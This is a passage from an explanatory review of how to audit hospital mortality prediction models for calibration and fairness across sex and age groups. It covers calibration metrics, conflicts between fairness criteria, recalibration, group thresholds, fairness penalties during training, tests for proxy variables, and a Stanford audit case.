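The calibration slope, *b*, is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. For example, with *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.7, 11% of patients with a predicted risk of 5% die, as do 73% of those with a predicted risk of 80%. A slope above 1 means the predictions are too close together. The calibration intercept, *a*, is ideally 0, and statisticians usually estimate it with *b* fixed at 1. A positive intercept means the model underestimates risk overall.

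*External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk* reports these measures for a heart surgery centre that serves Bogotá. EuroSCORE II, a European model of death after heart surgery, predicted that 3.1% of patients would die in hospital, but 7.9% did. The O/E ratio was 2.50, the intercept 1.03 and the slope 1.04. Correcting for an intercept of 1.03 multiplies the predicted odds of death by about 2.8, which raises a predicted risk of 2% to about 5%. Because the slope was close to 1, adding a constant to everyone's log-odds would correct most of the error. An older version of the score had a slope of 1.94, so its predictions were slightly too low for low-risk patients and far too low for high-risk ones.

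12.8% of the women and 5.8% of the men died, according to the published counts. The study calculated observed-to-expected (O/E) mortality ratios by type of operation, urgency and year, but not by sex, so it is unclear whether the scores underestimated women's risk more than men's.

A calibration curve plots the actual death rate against the predicted risk, either for tenths of the patients or as a smooth line. Perfect predictions lie on the diagonal, and where the curve is above it, the model underestimates risk. Drawing one curve for each group shows at which predicted risks the groups differ, provided each group has enough deaths at those risks.

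### Expected calibration error and the integrated calibration index

Two other measures reduce the distance from the diagonal to a single number. For the expected calibration error, the auditor sorts a group's patients into bands of predicted risk and calculates

ECE = sum over bands of (share of the group's patients in the band) × |death rate − average predicted risk|

The vertical bars mean that the sign is ignored, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel between bands. Here is an invented group of 1,000 older patients:

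| Predicted risk | Patients | Expected deaths | Actual deaths | Actual death rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 40 | 64 | 8% | 3 points |
| 30% | 200 | 60 | 36 | 18% | 12 points |

The O/E ratio is exactly 1, but the expected calibration error is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 12 = 4.8 percentage points, or 0.048.

The measured error depends on how patients are divided into bands of predicted risk. Most predicted risks of death are low, so bands of equal width put most patients into the lowest band, where overestimates and underestimates can cancel out. Bands with equal numbers of patients avoid this, but the top band may mix patients with very different risks. *KAISEN* calculates the error both ways and also reports the largest error in any band, since an average can hide a large error in one band.

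Calibration tends to look worse in small groups than it is. In a band of 100 patients whose true risk is 10%, chance alone would make the death rate differ from a perfect prediction by about 2.4 percentage points on average. In a band of 10,000 patients, the difference would be about 0.24 points. A higher calibration error among the over-80s may therefore mean only that there were fewer of them.

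The integrated calibration index is the average distance, across patients, between the smooth calibration curve and the diagonal, so it doesn't require risk bands. For EuroSCORE II in Bogotá it was 0.047, or 4.7 percentage points. Neither this index nor the band-based measure shows whether the predicted risks were too high or too low, so an audit should also report the O/E ratio or the intercept.

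### A Boston model at Stanford

Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022), in *Peeking into a black box*, tested a neural network that dozens of research teams had used as a benchmark. It predicts death in hospital from data on the first 48 hours of intensive care. Its developers trained it on Boston records from 2001 to 2012, and Röösli and colleagues applied it to 6,407 stays at Stanford from 2014 to 2019.

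| | Tested in Boston | Tested at Stanford | Retrained and tested at Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.861 | 0.827 | 0.872 |
| Actual death rate | 11.6% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| Average predicted risk | 10.4% | 7.0% | Still too low |
| False negative rate at a 50% threshold | 74% | 81% | 82% |

At Stanford, the ratio of observed to expected deaths (O/E) was about 1.45. The model underestimated risk for both sexes, but more so for women, who died more often than men (11.6% versus 9.2%). In Boston, calibration was similar for the two sexes, so an audit at the hospital where the model was built would not have detected the difference. The difference persisted after retraining.

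Röösli and colleagues conclude that the Boston model's performance did not differ by gender. This holds for AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve, which were similar for women and men when the model was tested, but their calibration results suggest a difference. The model also strongly underestimated risk for patients with Medicare, and the researchers warn that older patients could miss out on care as a result. This is plausible, but Medicare also covers some younger people with disabilities, and the researchers did not compare calibration by age, although the data included patients' ages.

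The cause is unknown. Missing data may have contributed, since about 14% of Stanford stays had no readings for some parts of the consciousness score, compared with 1% in Boston. The researchers attribute the many missed deaths to the rarity of death in the data, but the threshold is a simpler explanation, because when a tenth of patients die, even a well-calibrated model gives few patients a risk above 50%.

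A model can do well on one measure and poorly on another for the same group. After retraining, the model's average predicted risk matched the death rate more closely for Black patients than for any other ethnic group, but it ranked Black patients by risk far less accurately than those in any other group.

### Newer results by sex and age

In the 2026 model that Ismukhamedova and colleagues tested on MIMIC-IV, AUROC fell steeply with age, but average predicted risk stayed close to the death rate in every age band.

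| Group | Death rate | Average predicted risk minus death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 10.2% | −0.2 points |
| Women | 11.1% | 0.0 points |
| 18–49 | 5.8% | +0.4 points |
| 50–64 | 8.9% | 0.0 points |
| 65–79 | 11.4% | −0.5 points |
| 80 and over | 17.1% | −0.3 points |

These reassuring averages can hide larger errors among the patients at highest risk. In a version of the model without heart tracings or radiology reports, predicted risk was 0.5 points too low overall and 3.0 points too low among the tenth of patients with the highest risks. At the US hospitals in eICU, it was 1.9 points too high overall and 9.2 points too high in the top tenth. The study doesn't break the top tenth down by age or sex, but old people are probably over-represented in it, so these errors could affect them most.

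Leaving age out can produce much larger errors. Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025) studied the SOFA score in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*. The score counts failing organs, and many US states planned to use it to ration life support in a disaster. After adjusting the score to match overall mortality at ten hospitals around St. Louis, they tested it on 11,166 periods of life support there. Most of the patients had COVID-19. The outcome was death in intensive care or transfer to hospice.

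| Age | Predicted by SOFA alone | Actual | O/E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 13% | 5% | 0.4 |
| Over 80 | 14% | 31% | 2.2 |

Correcting the total left large errors in opposite directions. In a shortage, young patients who were likely to survive could have lost ventilators to older patients who were unlikely to survive. A score that included age was well calibrated across age groups, but its AUROC was still only 0.62.

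*Prognostic models for mortality and hospitalisation risk in a contemporary Australian chronic obstructive pulmonary disease cohort* fits separate models for women and men and reports a calibration intercept and slope for each. Predicted mortality risks below 10% were accurate, but higher predictions were too low, and all the slopes were greater than 1. For women, the error in average predicted risk at three and five years was small enough to be due to chance. Fitting a separate model for each sex therefore did not guarantee good calibration for either.

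An auditor's choice of groups can create an apparent error. *Interpretable Recalibration of a Sequential Organ Failure Assessment–Derived Score* reports an O/E ratio of 1.005 overall but 1.40 for intensive care stays of two days or less. Some stays are short because the patient died, so even a perfect model would seem to underestimate risk in that group. The groups, like a model's inputs, should depend only on what staff know when the model makes its prediction.

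Auditors can also use software to search for badly calibrated groups. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* repeatedly splits heart attack patients by their characteristics to find groups whose predicted risks differ from their outcomes. It found such groups even though the models were generally well calibrated overall. But a group can be as small as 50 patients, which would mean about five deaths at a death rate of 10%, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

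### Why the criteria conflict

A hospital might want error rates to be equal across groups, and also want an alert to imply the same risk of death in every group. The second aim requires equal precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged patients who die. When death rates differ between groups, an imperfect model generally can't achieve both.

The proof takes three steps. Suppose a group has *N* patients and a base rate of *p*.

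1. There are *pN* deaths, and the model flags *pN* × sensitivity of them.
2. For every flagged patient who dies, there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV flagged patients who survive. The number of false alarms is therefore *pN* × sensitivity × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV.
3. Dividing by the number of survivors, (1 − *p*)*N*, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × sensitivity

If two groups have the same PPV and sensitivity, only the first factor can differ between them, and it must differ if their base rates differ.

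| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Base rate | 20% | 5% |
| Deaths | 200 | 50 |
| Deaths flagged (sensitivity 0.6) | 120 | 30 |
| Survivors flagged (PPV 0.5) | 120 | 30 |
| All survivors | 800 | 950 |
| False positive rate | 15% | 3.2% |

The formula comes from *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), a paper on racial bias in predicting reoffending. Journalists had shown that a US reoffending score wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. The score's maker replied that its predictive values were equal for the two groups. Both claims could be true because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants.

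The conflict matters more when base rates are further apart. In Ismukhamedova and colleagues' data, death rates were 11.1% for women and 10.2% for men. If PPV and sensitivity were equal across groups, the false positive rate would be only about a tenth higher for women, say 11% instead of 10%. For patients aged 80 and over, it would be more than three times the rate for those under 50. A hospital can therefore come close to meeting both criteria for sex, but not for age. *Development of a Mortality Prediction Model for Incarcerated Adults to Identify Palliative Care Needs* checks both sensitivity and PPV by race, ethnicity and sex and accepts a range of differences, which is reasonable where base rates are similar.

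A related theorem, which Chouldechova credits to Kleinberg and colleagues, concerns the predicted risks themselves and needs no threshold. It says that three things can't generally hold together: calibration in each group, equal average predicted risk among those who died, and equal average predicted risk among those who survived. If *D* is the average risk given to patients who died and *S* the average given to survivors, good calibration requires the group's overall average to equal its base rate:

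*p* = *pD* + (1 − *p*)*S*, and so *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) = *S* ÷ (1 − *D*)

Two groups with the same *D* and *S* must then have the same base rate, unless the model is perfect (*D* = 1 and *S* = 0).

The two results differ because calibration doesn't guarantee equal predictive values. The earlier invented formula with ages 45 and 80 was perfectly calibrated, but at a 10% threshold, 17% of the flagged 45-year-olds and 34% of the flagged 80-year-olds would die, because the older patients' risks were further above the threshold. Among those who died, average predicted risk was also lower at age 45 (13%) than at age 80 (34%). In a real example, the Penn palliative care model had similar calibration for Black and white patients but unequal errors.

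*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that false positive rates should be expected to differ between groups when base rates differ. A group's rate can also fall without sparing any patient a false alarm. If a hospital admitted 400 more patients from group A, all healthy and none flagged, the group's false positive rate would fall from 15% to 10%, but the same 120 survivors would still get false alarms.

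Which criterion to relax depends on how the model is used. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most when a flag leads to further review, while calibration may matter most when a doctor reads the score and applies one threshold. Comparisons of intensive care units also need calibration, because they rely on the sum of the predicted risks.

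### Recalibrating by group

If predicted risks are wrong in one group, the hospital can correct them by estimating an intercept, and perhaps a slope, for each group. In the first invented example, this would multiply women's odds of death by roughly 1.3 and men's by roughly 0.7. At a 10% threshold, the model would start flagging women whose original predicted risk was between 8% and 10%, and stop flagging men whose original predicted risk was between 10% and 13%. The AUROC for each sex would not change.

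Recalibrating each group takes little work and keeps the meaning of a predicted risk, so it is usually the best repair to try first. But it isn't designed to equalize error rates. The invented model for ages 45 and 80 needs no recalibration, yet it misses a much larger share of deaths at 45 than at 80. In a synthetic test reported in *KAISEN*, group recalibration did not reliably narrow gaps in error rates.

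A correction estimated at one hospital may also fail at others. Ismukhamedova and colleagues rescaled all predictions by one number estimated from Boston data. This lowered expected calibration error in Boston from 0.016 to 0.006 but raised it in eICU from 0.029 to 0.036. A correction for a single group is estimated from fewer deaths and is likely to be less stable, so each hospital should estimate its own corrections and recheck them as its patients change.

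### Separate thresholds

A hospital can directly equalise the share of deaths missed in each group by flagging each group at a different risk threshold, without changing the predicted risks. Li, Yoon and colleagues (2021) tried this on New York patients with COVID-19 in *Identifying and mitigating bias in algorithms used to manage patients in a pandemic*. The table gives the sensitivity of example models that predict death.

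| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 55% | 96% |
| Women | 40% | 96% |
| Under 62 | 34% | 90% |
| 62 and over | 53% | 96% |

AUROC hardly changed, since it doesn't depend on the threshold. But the researchers also required a sensitivity of more than 85%, which lowered the thresholds for everyone. There is little room for a gap when a model identifies nearly all deaths, so the experiment doesn't show what would be lost by requiring equality alone. Li and colleagues acknowledge that false positives rose. The examples also make the problem look more common than it was. Of 100 mortality models trained on different samples, only three had a statistically significant gap by sex and 17 by age.

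If men and women have separate thresholds, two patients with the same predicted risk can get different care because of their sex. As with the 45- and 80-year-olds, this is justified if the harms of errors differ between the groups, but harder to defend if the only aim is to make two percentages match.

Recalibration by group and separate thresholds both require the group variable when the model is used. Age and sex are nearly always in the record, so the practical obstacle is small, but the legal one may be larger. According to Hermsen and colleagues, many US states removed age from their plans for rationing life support after guidance from the federal Office for Civil Rights. A hospital that left sex or age out of its model on principle would also be reintroducing that variable if it used either method.

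### Penalties during training

Developers can instead train the model to avoid unequal predictions. Training normally minimises prediction error. With a penalty, it minimises

prediction error + λ × difference between groups

where a larger λ puts more weight on equality. The model needs the group variable during training but not necessarily afterwards.

Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) ran the broadest test of this method in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*. They trained neural networks on 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient characteristic. For death in hospital, they used 198,644 patients at Stanford and 26,170 in MIMIC-III, and compared groups by sex, age, and race or ethnicity. They tried six penalties, each at ten values of λ. The penalties penalised differences between groups in predicted risk, either among all patients,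 among only those who had the outcome, or separately among those who had it and those who did not.

Without penalties, the models tended to be well calibrated in every group, although AUROC and the distribution of predicted risks differed between groups. Penalties of the first two kinds usually reduced the difference they targeted. With few exceptions, they also made predictions worse for every group, and more so as λ rose. Calibration within groups generally got worse too. In the Stanford mortality models, all the penalties by age made calibration differ between age groups, and most of the new error was in a few groups.

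A penalty adds no information about who will die, so it can often close a gap between groups only by adding errors, as the proof by Chen and colleagues implies. Penalising differences in predicted risk between groups across all patients is also a poor aim for a mortality model, because a patient of 80 is more likely to die than one of 30.

The effects varied. For readmission within 30 days, a different outcome, one penalty raised AUROC among Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69. Pfohl and colleagues note that setting equality as a constraint might reduce performance less than adding a penalty.

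*Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness‐Aware Machine Learning Models*, a newer study, reports a more favourable result, though its evidence is about race. One fairness-aware training method cut the integrated calibration index for Black patients from 0.518 to 0.299. The overall index barely changed, from 0.437 to 0.427, and calibration became slightly worse for white and Asian patients. But if the index is on the usual probability scale, the original predictions were off by more than 40 percentage points on average. A model that poorly calibrated can be improved for one group with little harm to others. The Stanford models had much less room for this because they started out well calibrated.

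## Testing whether other variables reveal sex and age

Some developers leave sex or age out of a mortality model, hoping its predictions will not depend on them. But the remaining inputs may still carry information about the omitted characteristic. A variable or combination of variables that does this is called a proxy. In surgical data, for example, ideal body weight can be a proxy for sex because the usual formulas for it differ between men and women.

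Auditors can check for proxies for sex or age in four ways. They can try to predict the characteristic from the model's other inputs, or from its internal calculations, to see whether either contains that information. They can also swap the recorded characteristic, or trace how much of a prediction comes through each input or causal path, to test whether predictions depend on the characteristic.

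### Predicting sex or age from the other inputs

The auditor deletes sex from the mortality model's input data and trains a second model to predict sex from the remaining variables. The closer the second model's AUROC on new patients is to 1, the more those variables reveal about sex. For age, the second model can predict whether a patient is above a cut-off. The second model should use all the remaining variables together, because several that each carry little information about sex may reveal it in combination. A test that uses only the auditor's list of suspected proxies can fail without the auditor noticing if the list is wrong.

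Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, ran this check for race using only heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation from US intensive care patients in eICU. They matched 844 Black and 844 white patients by age, sex, diagnosis and severity, but a model based on decision trees could still tell the groups apart with an AUROC of 0.74. Logistic regression reached 0.61, so an auditor who used only that method would have missed much of the information.

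The check can also help identify which variables reveal the information. With oxygen readings from a finger sensor, plus heart and breathing rates, AUROC was 0.72. Replacing the sensor readings with measurements from an artery lowered it to 0.60. Skin colour affects finger sensors, which probably explains much of the difference. Sex and age must show up in other variables, such as blood creatinine, which tends to be higher in men because they have more muscle.

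### Probing the model's internal representation

A neural network turns a patient's data into a list of numbers, called a representation, which it uses to calculate the risk of death. To probe the representation, the auditor leaves the trained network unchanged and trains a small second model to predict sex or age from each patient's representation.

Liao and Voldman (2023), in *Learning and DiSentangling Patient Static Information from Time-series Electronic HEalth Record (STEER)*, tested mortality models this way. They used 38,766 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV and trained three types of neural network to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of measurements. The networks received no demographic data and reached AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.890. The probes then predicted sex, whether a patient was at least 67 (the median age), and whether a patient was Black or white. As a control,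 they also predicted these characteristics directly from the original measurements. The table shows the results for the transformer, the network that retained the most information.

| Source of the prediction | Sex | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original measurements, MIMIC-IV | 0.857 | 0.876 | 0.833 |
| Mortality model's representation, MIMIC-IV | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.810 |
| Mortality model's representation, eICU | 0.729 | 0.786 | 0.767 |

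AUROCs for the other two networks were at most 0.03 lower. The researchers applied the mortality model and the probe to eICU without retraining either, and the probe recovered sex much less accurately. This may be because the representation held less information about sex at other hospitals, or only because the Boston probe no longer decoded it correctly.

The representation was nearly as informative as the original measurements, so training to predict death had removed little information. The networks need not have learned to detect sex, because even an untrained network passes on much of what it receives. Probing an untrained network would be a useful further control. Liao and Voldman got similar results from networks they trained to forecast organ failure instead of death, which also suggests that the probes mostly measured what was in the data.

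The researchers then added 18 facts about each patient, including age, sex, race and earlier illnesses, to one of the organ failure models. Its error did not fall, and they concluded that the measurements already contained this information. But the error could equally have stayed the same because age and sex add little to a 24-hour forecast of organ failure. The result might have been different for predicting death, where age matters more.

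Liao and Voldman also designed a network that stores sensitive information in one part of its representation, which developers can then discard. They could predict sex, age or race from that part with 91% to 96% of the AUROC that the original measurements gave, while the error in forecasting organ failure rose by 2% to 4%. These figures show only that the sensitive part contains the characteristic, so an auditor would have to probe the rest of the representation to establish that it doesn't.

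There seems to be no direct replication for sex and age in mortality models since 2025. The closest is the study of vital signs, which predicted race from the inputs rather than from a mortality model. Researchers have repeated the probing mainly in medical imaging. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, found information about age, race and sex in models for chest X-rays and images of the eye and skin.

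### When a probe finds nothing

A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) notes that the result depends on how powerful the probe is and which part of the model it examines. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted numbers, may miss a pattern that a small neural network would find.

Information can also cancel out across patients who died and patients who survived. Suppose that 10% of younger and 40% of older patients die, and that the representation contains a number with these averages:

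| | Survived | Died | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger patients | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Older patients | 13 | 3 | 9 |

A linear probe would not detect age from this number, because both age groups average 9. But older patients average 3 points more than younger ones, both among survivors and among those who died.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this problem is general when a characteristic is associated with the outcome, as age is with death. If developers erase all overall linear information about age but keep any linear signal about death, some linear information about age must remain among patients with the same outcome. The researchers also found this effect in chest X-rays when they erased information about whether a patient had a chest tube. Across all patients, the images then revealed less about the tubes than the diagnosis alone did, but among patients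 with the same diagnosis they still showed who had a tube. An auditor should therefore also run the probe separately on patients who died and patients who survived.

### Encoding versus use

A model can contain information about sex without that information affecting its predictions. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) distinguishes whether a variable could act as a proxy from whether the model uses it as one. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) likewise defines proxy use as requiring both a strong association with the characteristic and a causal influence on the output. Probes test only for the association.

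One way to test whether a model uses a patient characteristic is to remove that information and see how its predictions change. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this with 230,697 X-rays from Boston in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. They subtracted the part of each image's representation that a characteristic could predict linearly, then retrained a classifier to detect ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs. The study did not test predictions of death.

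| Characteristic | AUROC of the probe | Average fall in AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest characteristic to recover, but removing it hardly affected performance. Removing heart failure, which was harder to recover, reduced performance far more. The strength of the association between the characteristic and the finding best predicted the performance loss, explaining about half of its variation.

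If the same holds for mortality models, they are more likely to depend on hidden information about age than about sex, because death rates differ far more between age groups than between the sexes.

However, an unchanged AUROC is not conclusive, because removing information about sex could raise some patients' predicted risks and lower others' without changing overall performance. The subtraction was also incomplete, since a nonlinear probe could still recover sex with an AUROC of 0.97. Kim and colleagues repeated the test for five characteristics with a nonlinear form of removal, and sex and race again mattered least.

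### Erasing demographics from chest X-ray models

*Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, November 2026) reports how erasing demographic information affects errors in different groups. This evidence also comes from imaging. Askari and Golnari took chest X-rays of 15,000 patients from the CheXpert collection and obtained representations from existing image models, including BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO. They then used a method called LEACE to erase the sex, age and race information that a linear model can recover. The table gives the AUROC of linear and nonlinear probes before and after erasure.

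| Image model and characteristic | Linear, before | Linear, after | Nonlinear, before | Nonlinear, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, sex | 0.893 | 0.564 | 0.914 | 0.794 |
| BiomedCLIP, age | 0.746 | 0.442 | 0.820 | 0.561 |
| RAD-DINO, sex | 0.998 | 0.683 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| RAD-DINO, age | 0.872 | 0.511 | 0.853 | 0.692 |

For RAD-DINO, the nonlinear probe still recovered sex almost perfectly after erasure. An auditor with only a linear probe would have thought most of the information about sex was gone.

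Erasure reduced the age disparity. Before erasure, the rate at which classifiers built on BiomedCLIP wrongly called sick patients healthy was 16.7 percentage points higher for patients under 40 than for the largest age group. Afterwards the gap was 5.4 points. For RAD-DINO it fell only from 13.6 to 10.1 points. Overall AUROC dropped by 0.01 to 0.02. BiomedCLIP classifiers had missed illness slightly less often in patients aged 80 and over than in the largest group, but after erasure they missed it slightly more often. Differences between the sexes were close to zero throughout.

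These results suggest that the predictions depended on something linked to age, but not necessarily on age itself. Erasing age also removes signs of illness that are more common in old people, and the researchers erased sex and race at the same time. They repeated the experiment only three times, so the confidence intervals are rough.

Kim and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Subtracting age, heart failure and an irregular heartbeat did not narrow the age gap in their models. But they compared AUROC between age groups, whereas Askari and Golnari compared errors at a threshold. Erasure can change such errors without changing AUROC, so both results may be right.

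### Swapping the recorded characteristic

If the model has sex or age as an input, the auditor can change that value for a patient, keep every other input the same, and compare the two predictions. In the earlier invented formula, changing age from 45 to 80 at a severity of 1 raises the predicted risk from 7% to 23%.

Such a test can miss influence that runs through proxies. Suppose a hospital compares two models on equal numbers of men and women. Both models start with log-odds of death of −2 for every patient. Model A adds 0.4 for men. Model B gives recorded sex no weight but adds 0.4 for anyone whose ideal body weight is above a cut-off, which applies to 90% of men and 10% of women.

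| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk, women | 11.9% | 12.4% |
| Average predicted risk, men | 16.8% | 16.3% |
| Difference | 4.9 points | 3.9 points |
| Change when the auditor swaps recorded sex | 4.9 points | 0 |

Model B passes the swap test perfectly but keeps four-fifths of the difference between men and women. A model without sex as an input would also pass, however strongly its other inputs revealed sex.

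The test can also mislead by creating unrealistic patient records. If the auditor changes an 85-year-old's age to 30, the record may still contain dementia and two hip replacements. The model has probably never learned from such a patient, so its prediction means little.

A more careful swap would also change whatever else would have been different. Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, attempted this with the records of 129,633 Stanford patients. Their method has three steps:

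1. Infer hidden background factors from the patient's record.
2. Change the sensitive characteristic.
3. Generate the record and the outcome that would have followed.

The researchers then trained models to give the real and the generated patient similar predictions if both had the same outcome. When they did this for race, AUROC for death in hospital fell from 0.893 to 0.80 at the strongest setting.

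Nobody can observe the generated patient, and many different causal explanations fit the same hospital data but imply different records for that patient. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that a model might pass their test and still be unfair if the assumed causal explanation is wrong. A plain swap avoids this problem but answers a narrower question.

### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Feature attribution divides each prediction among the model's inputs. In Model B, ideal body weight adds 0.2 to the log-odds for patients above the cut-off and subtracts 0.2 for patients below it, relative to the average patient.

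Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, proposes a test based on these contributions. The auditor calculates them for every patient and trains a second model to predict the patient's group from them. An AUROC clearly above 0.5 means that the contributions differ between groups. For Model B, they would predict sex with an AUROC of 0.90, so this test would catch the proxy that the swap missed. If the model ignored ideal body weight, every contribution would be zero and the AUROC would be 0.5, even though weight would still reveal sex. The test therefore comes closer than a probe to measuring what the model uses, and it doesn't require knowing who died.

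However, this test can't separate a proxy from a real difference in health. If more men than women arrive in septic shock, blood pressure's contributions will differ by sex in any good mortality model. A test by age would almost always find a difference. Attributions are also ambiguous when inputs overlap, because different methods may split the credit differently between sex and ideal body weight. The thesis tests its method only on artificial data and US census data, so its value for hospital models hasn't been shown.

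### Separating direct from indirect effects

Causal analysis tries to explain why groups differ. It divides the difference into three parts:

- The **direct effect** is what remains when only the characteristic changes and the patient's health stays the same.
- The **indirect effect** runs through consequences of the characteristic, such as illness or severity on arrival.
- The **confounded effect** comes from background factors that differ between the groups, such as age when the comparison is by race.

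Plečko, Secombe and colleagues (2025), in *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity*, applied this to deaths after admission to intensive care, using about a million Australian admissions and 38,844 from MIMIC-IV. They studied race and ethnicity, and looked at actual deaths rather than a model's predictions. In the table, a positive number means higher mortality in the majority group.

| | Non-Indigenous minus Indigenous, Australia | White minus Black, Boston |
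|---|---|---|
| Confounded | +1.8 points | +1.1 points |
| Indirect | −2.7 points | −1.3 points |
| Direct | +0.5 points | +1.0 point |
| Total difference | −0.4 points | +0.8 points |

The totals are small and have opposite signs in the two countries, but the three parts have the same signs in both. Minority patients were younger, which lowered their mortality, but they had worse chronic health and more emergency admissions, which raised it. An audit that measured only the total would miss these opposing effects. *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (2026) also finds opposing effects behind a near-zero racial difference in survival in intensive care data from Australia and New Zealand.

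A direct effect may reflect who gets admitted to intensive care rather than biology or discrimination. Among patients who were alike on every measured variable, minority patients were more likely to survive. Plečko and colleagues suggest that poor access to primary care sends more of them to intensive care with preventable problems, so those admitted are less ill than they appear in the records. In Australia, Indigenous people were nearly three times as likely to enter intensive care for a medical reason. Admission could also influence the direct effect of sex, since women may have to be sicker than men to enter intensive care.

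*A pipeline for enabling path-specific causal fairness in observational health data* (Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to models' predictions, with diagnoses rather than deaths as the outcomes. In one test, a model predicted heart attacks among patients with existing heart disease. The table shows, for each path, how much more likely men were than women to get the diagnosis or to be flagged by the model.

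| | Recorded diagnoses | Model's flags |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.3 points | 7.3 points |
| Indirect | 0.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Confounded | −0.1 points | −0.5 points |

The model appears to have greatly increased both the direct and the indirect effect. Some of the increase may come from the threshold, which balanced sensitivity and specificity. If heart attacks were rare, the model would flag many more patients than had one, and differences between men and women would also grow.

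Separating the direct and indirect effects lets developers see how much each correction lowers AUROC. Resampling the training data eliminated the direct effect and barely changed AUROC (0.809, against 0.812 before). Discarding the inputs that differed most between the sexes cut the indirect effect to 2.7 points but lowered AUROC to 0.695. A hospital might accept the first change and reject the second, because many of the discarded inputs presumably described real illness.

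Leaving gender and race out of the model did not help. The direct effect of gender stayed above 5 points and the indirect effect above 14. Strictly, gender cannot directly affect the predictions of a model that isn't given it. Kashyap and colleagues probably found a direct effect because they reduced each clinical record to its most predictive features before estimating the effects, so influence through the features they dropped counted as direct. The share of an effect that is "direct" therefore depends on which variables the analyst includes.

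Whether a variable's influence counts as indirect or confounded depends partly on how the analyst classifies the variable. Plečko and colleagues treat chronic illness as a consequence of race, so they count its influence as indirect. Kashyap and colleagues treat illnesses known before the visit as background factors, so they count their influence as confounded. The data can't show which classification is right. Both analyses assume that no important unmeasured factor affects both group membership and the outcome, and that each group contains patients comparable to those in the other.

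These assumptions are particularly hard to meet for age. Ageing causes much chronic illness, so treating that illness as background would hide a large part of age's effect. Holding health constant also means comparing 80-year-olds with equally frail 45-year-olds, who are rare. For sex, comparable patients are easier to find, but earlier illness could still be either background or a consequence of sex. An auditor should run the analysis both ways and report how much the direct and indirect effects change.

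## How hospitals run these audits and how reliable they are

To audit a mortality model, a hospital must combine each patient's predicted risk, outcome, age and sex. These data are often stored in separate systems, and staff may have to wait months to learn which patients died. The shortcuts audit teams take to get around these problems limit what they can conclude.

### The Stanford audit

*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) describes one audit from the first sample size calculation to the final presentation. Stanford's hospitals were considering two models to prompt advance care planning, in which clinicians ask seriously ill patients what care they would want. The End-of-Life Index from Epic, which makes Stanford's records system, is a logistic regression that predicts death within 12 months from 46 inputs, including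 age, sex and insurance. Stanford's own model combines many decision trees, has 13,189 inputs and runs only for patients in hospital. The team tested the Epic model in primary care, and both models among cancer inpatients and general medical inpatients.

The team used clinicians' answers to the "surprise question" as labels rather than waiting to see who died. The question asks whether the clinician would be surprised if the patient died within a year, or within two years in primary care. An answer of "no" counted as a positive label. The team offered chocolates as an incentive and got answers for 344 of 386 primary care patients and 413 of 545 general medical stays. Two oncologists on the audit team labelled all the cancer patients.

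The team then had to drop many labels because it couldn't link them to a prediction. Of 409 usable labels in general medicine, 305 had a matching Epic score and 225 had a matching Stanford score.

| Setting and model | Patients or stays | Flagged | Sensitivity | PPV | O/E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care, Epic | 338 | 9% | 0.37 | 0.83 | 4.1 |
| Cancer, Epic | 150 | 21% | 0.27 | 0.88 | 3.0 |
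| Cancer, Stanford | 114 | 75% | 0.89 | 0.82 | 1.7 |
| General medicine, Epic | 305 | 11% | 0.20 | 0.76 | 2.5 |
| General medicine, Stanford | 225 | 38% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 1.5 |

The Stanford model appears much better than the Epic model partly because it flagged over three times as many inpatients, which raised its sensitivity. Its threshold was 25%, compared with 45% for the Epic model in the same settings. The doctors could also see the Stanford model's flags when they gave their answers, and one oncologist sometimes consulted them for rarer cancers.

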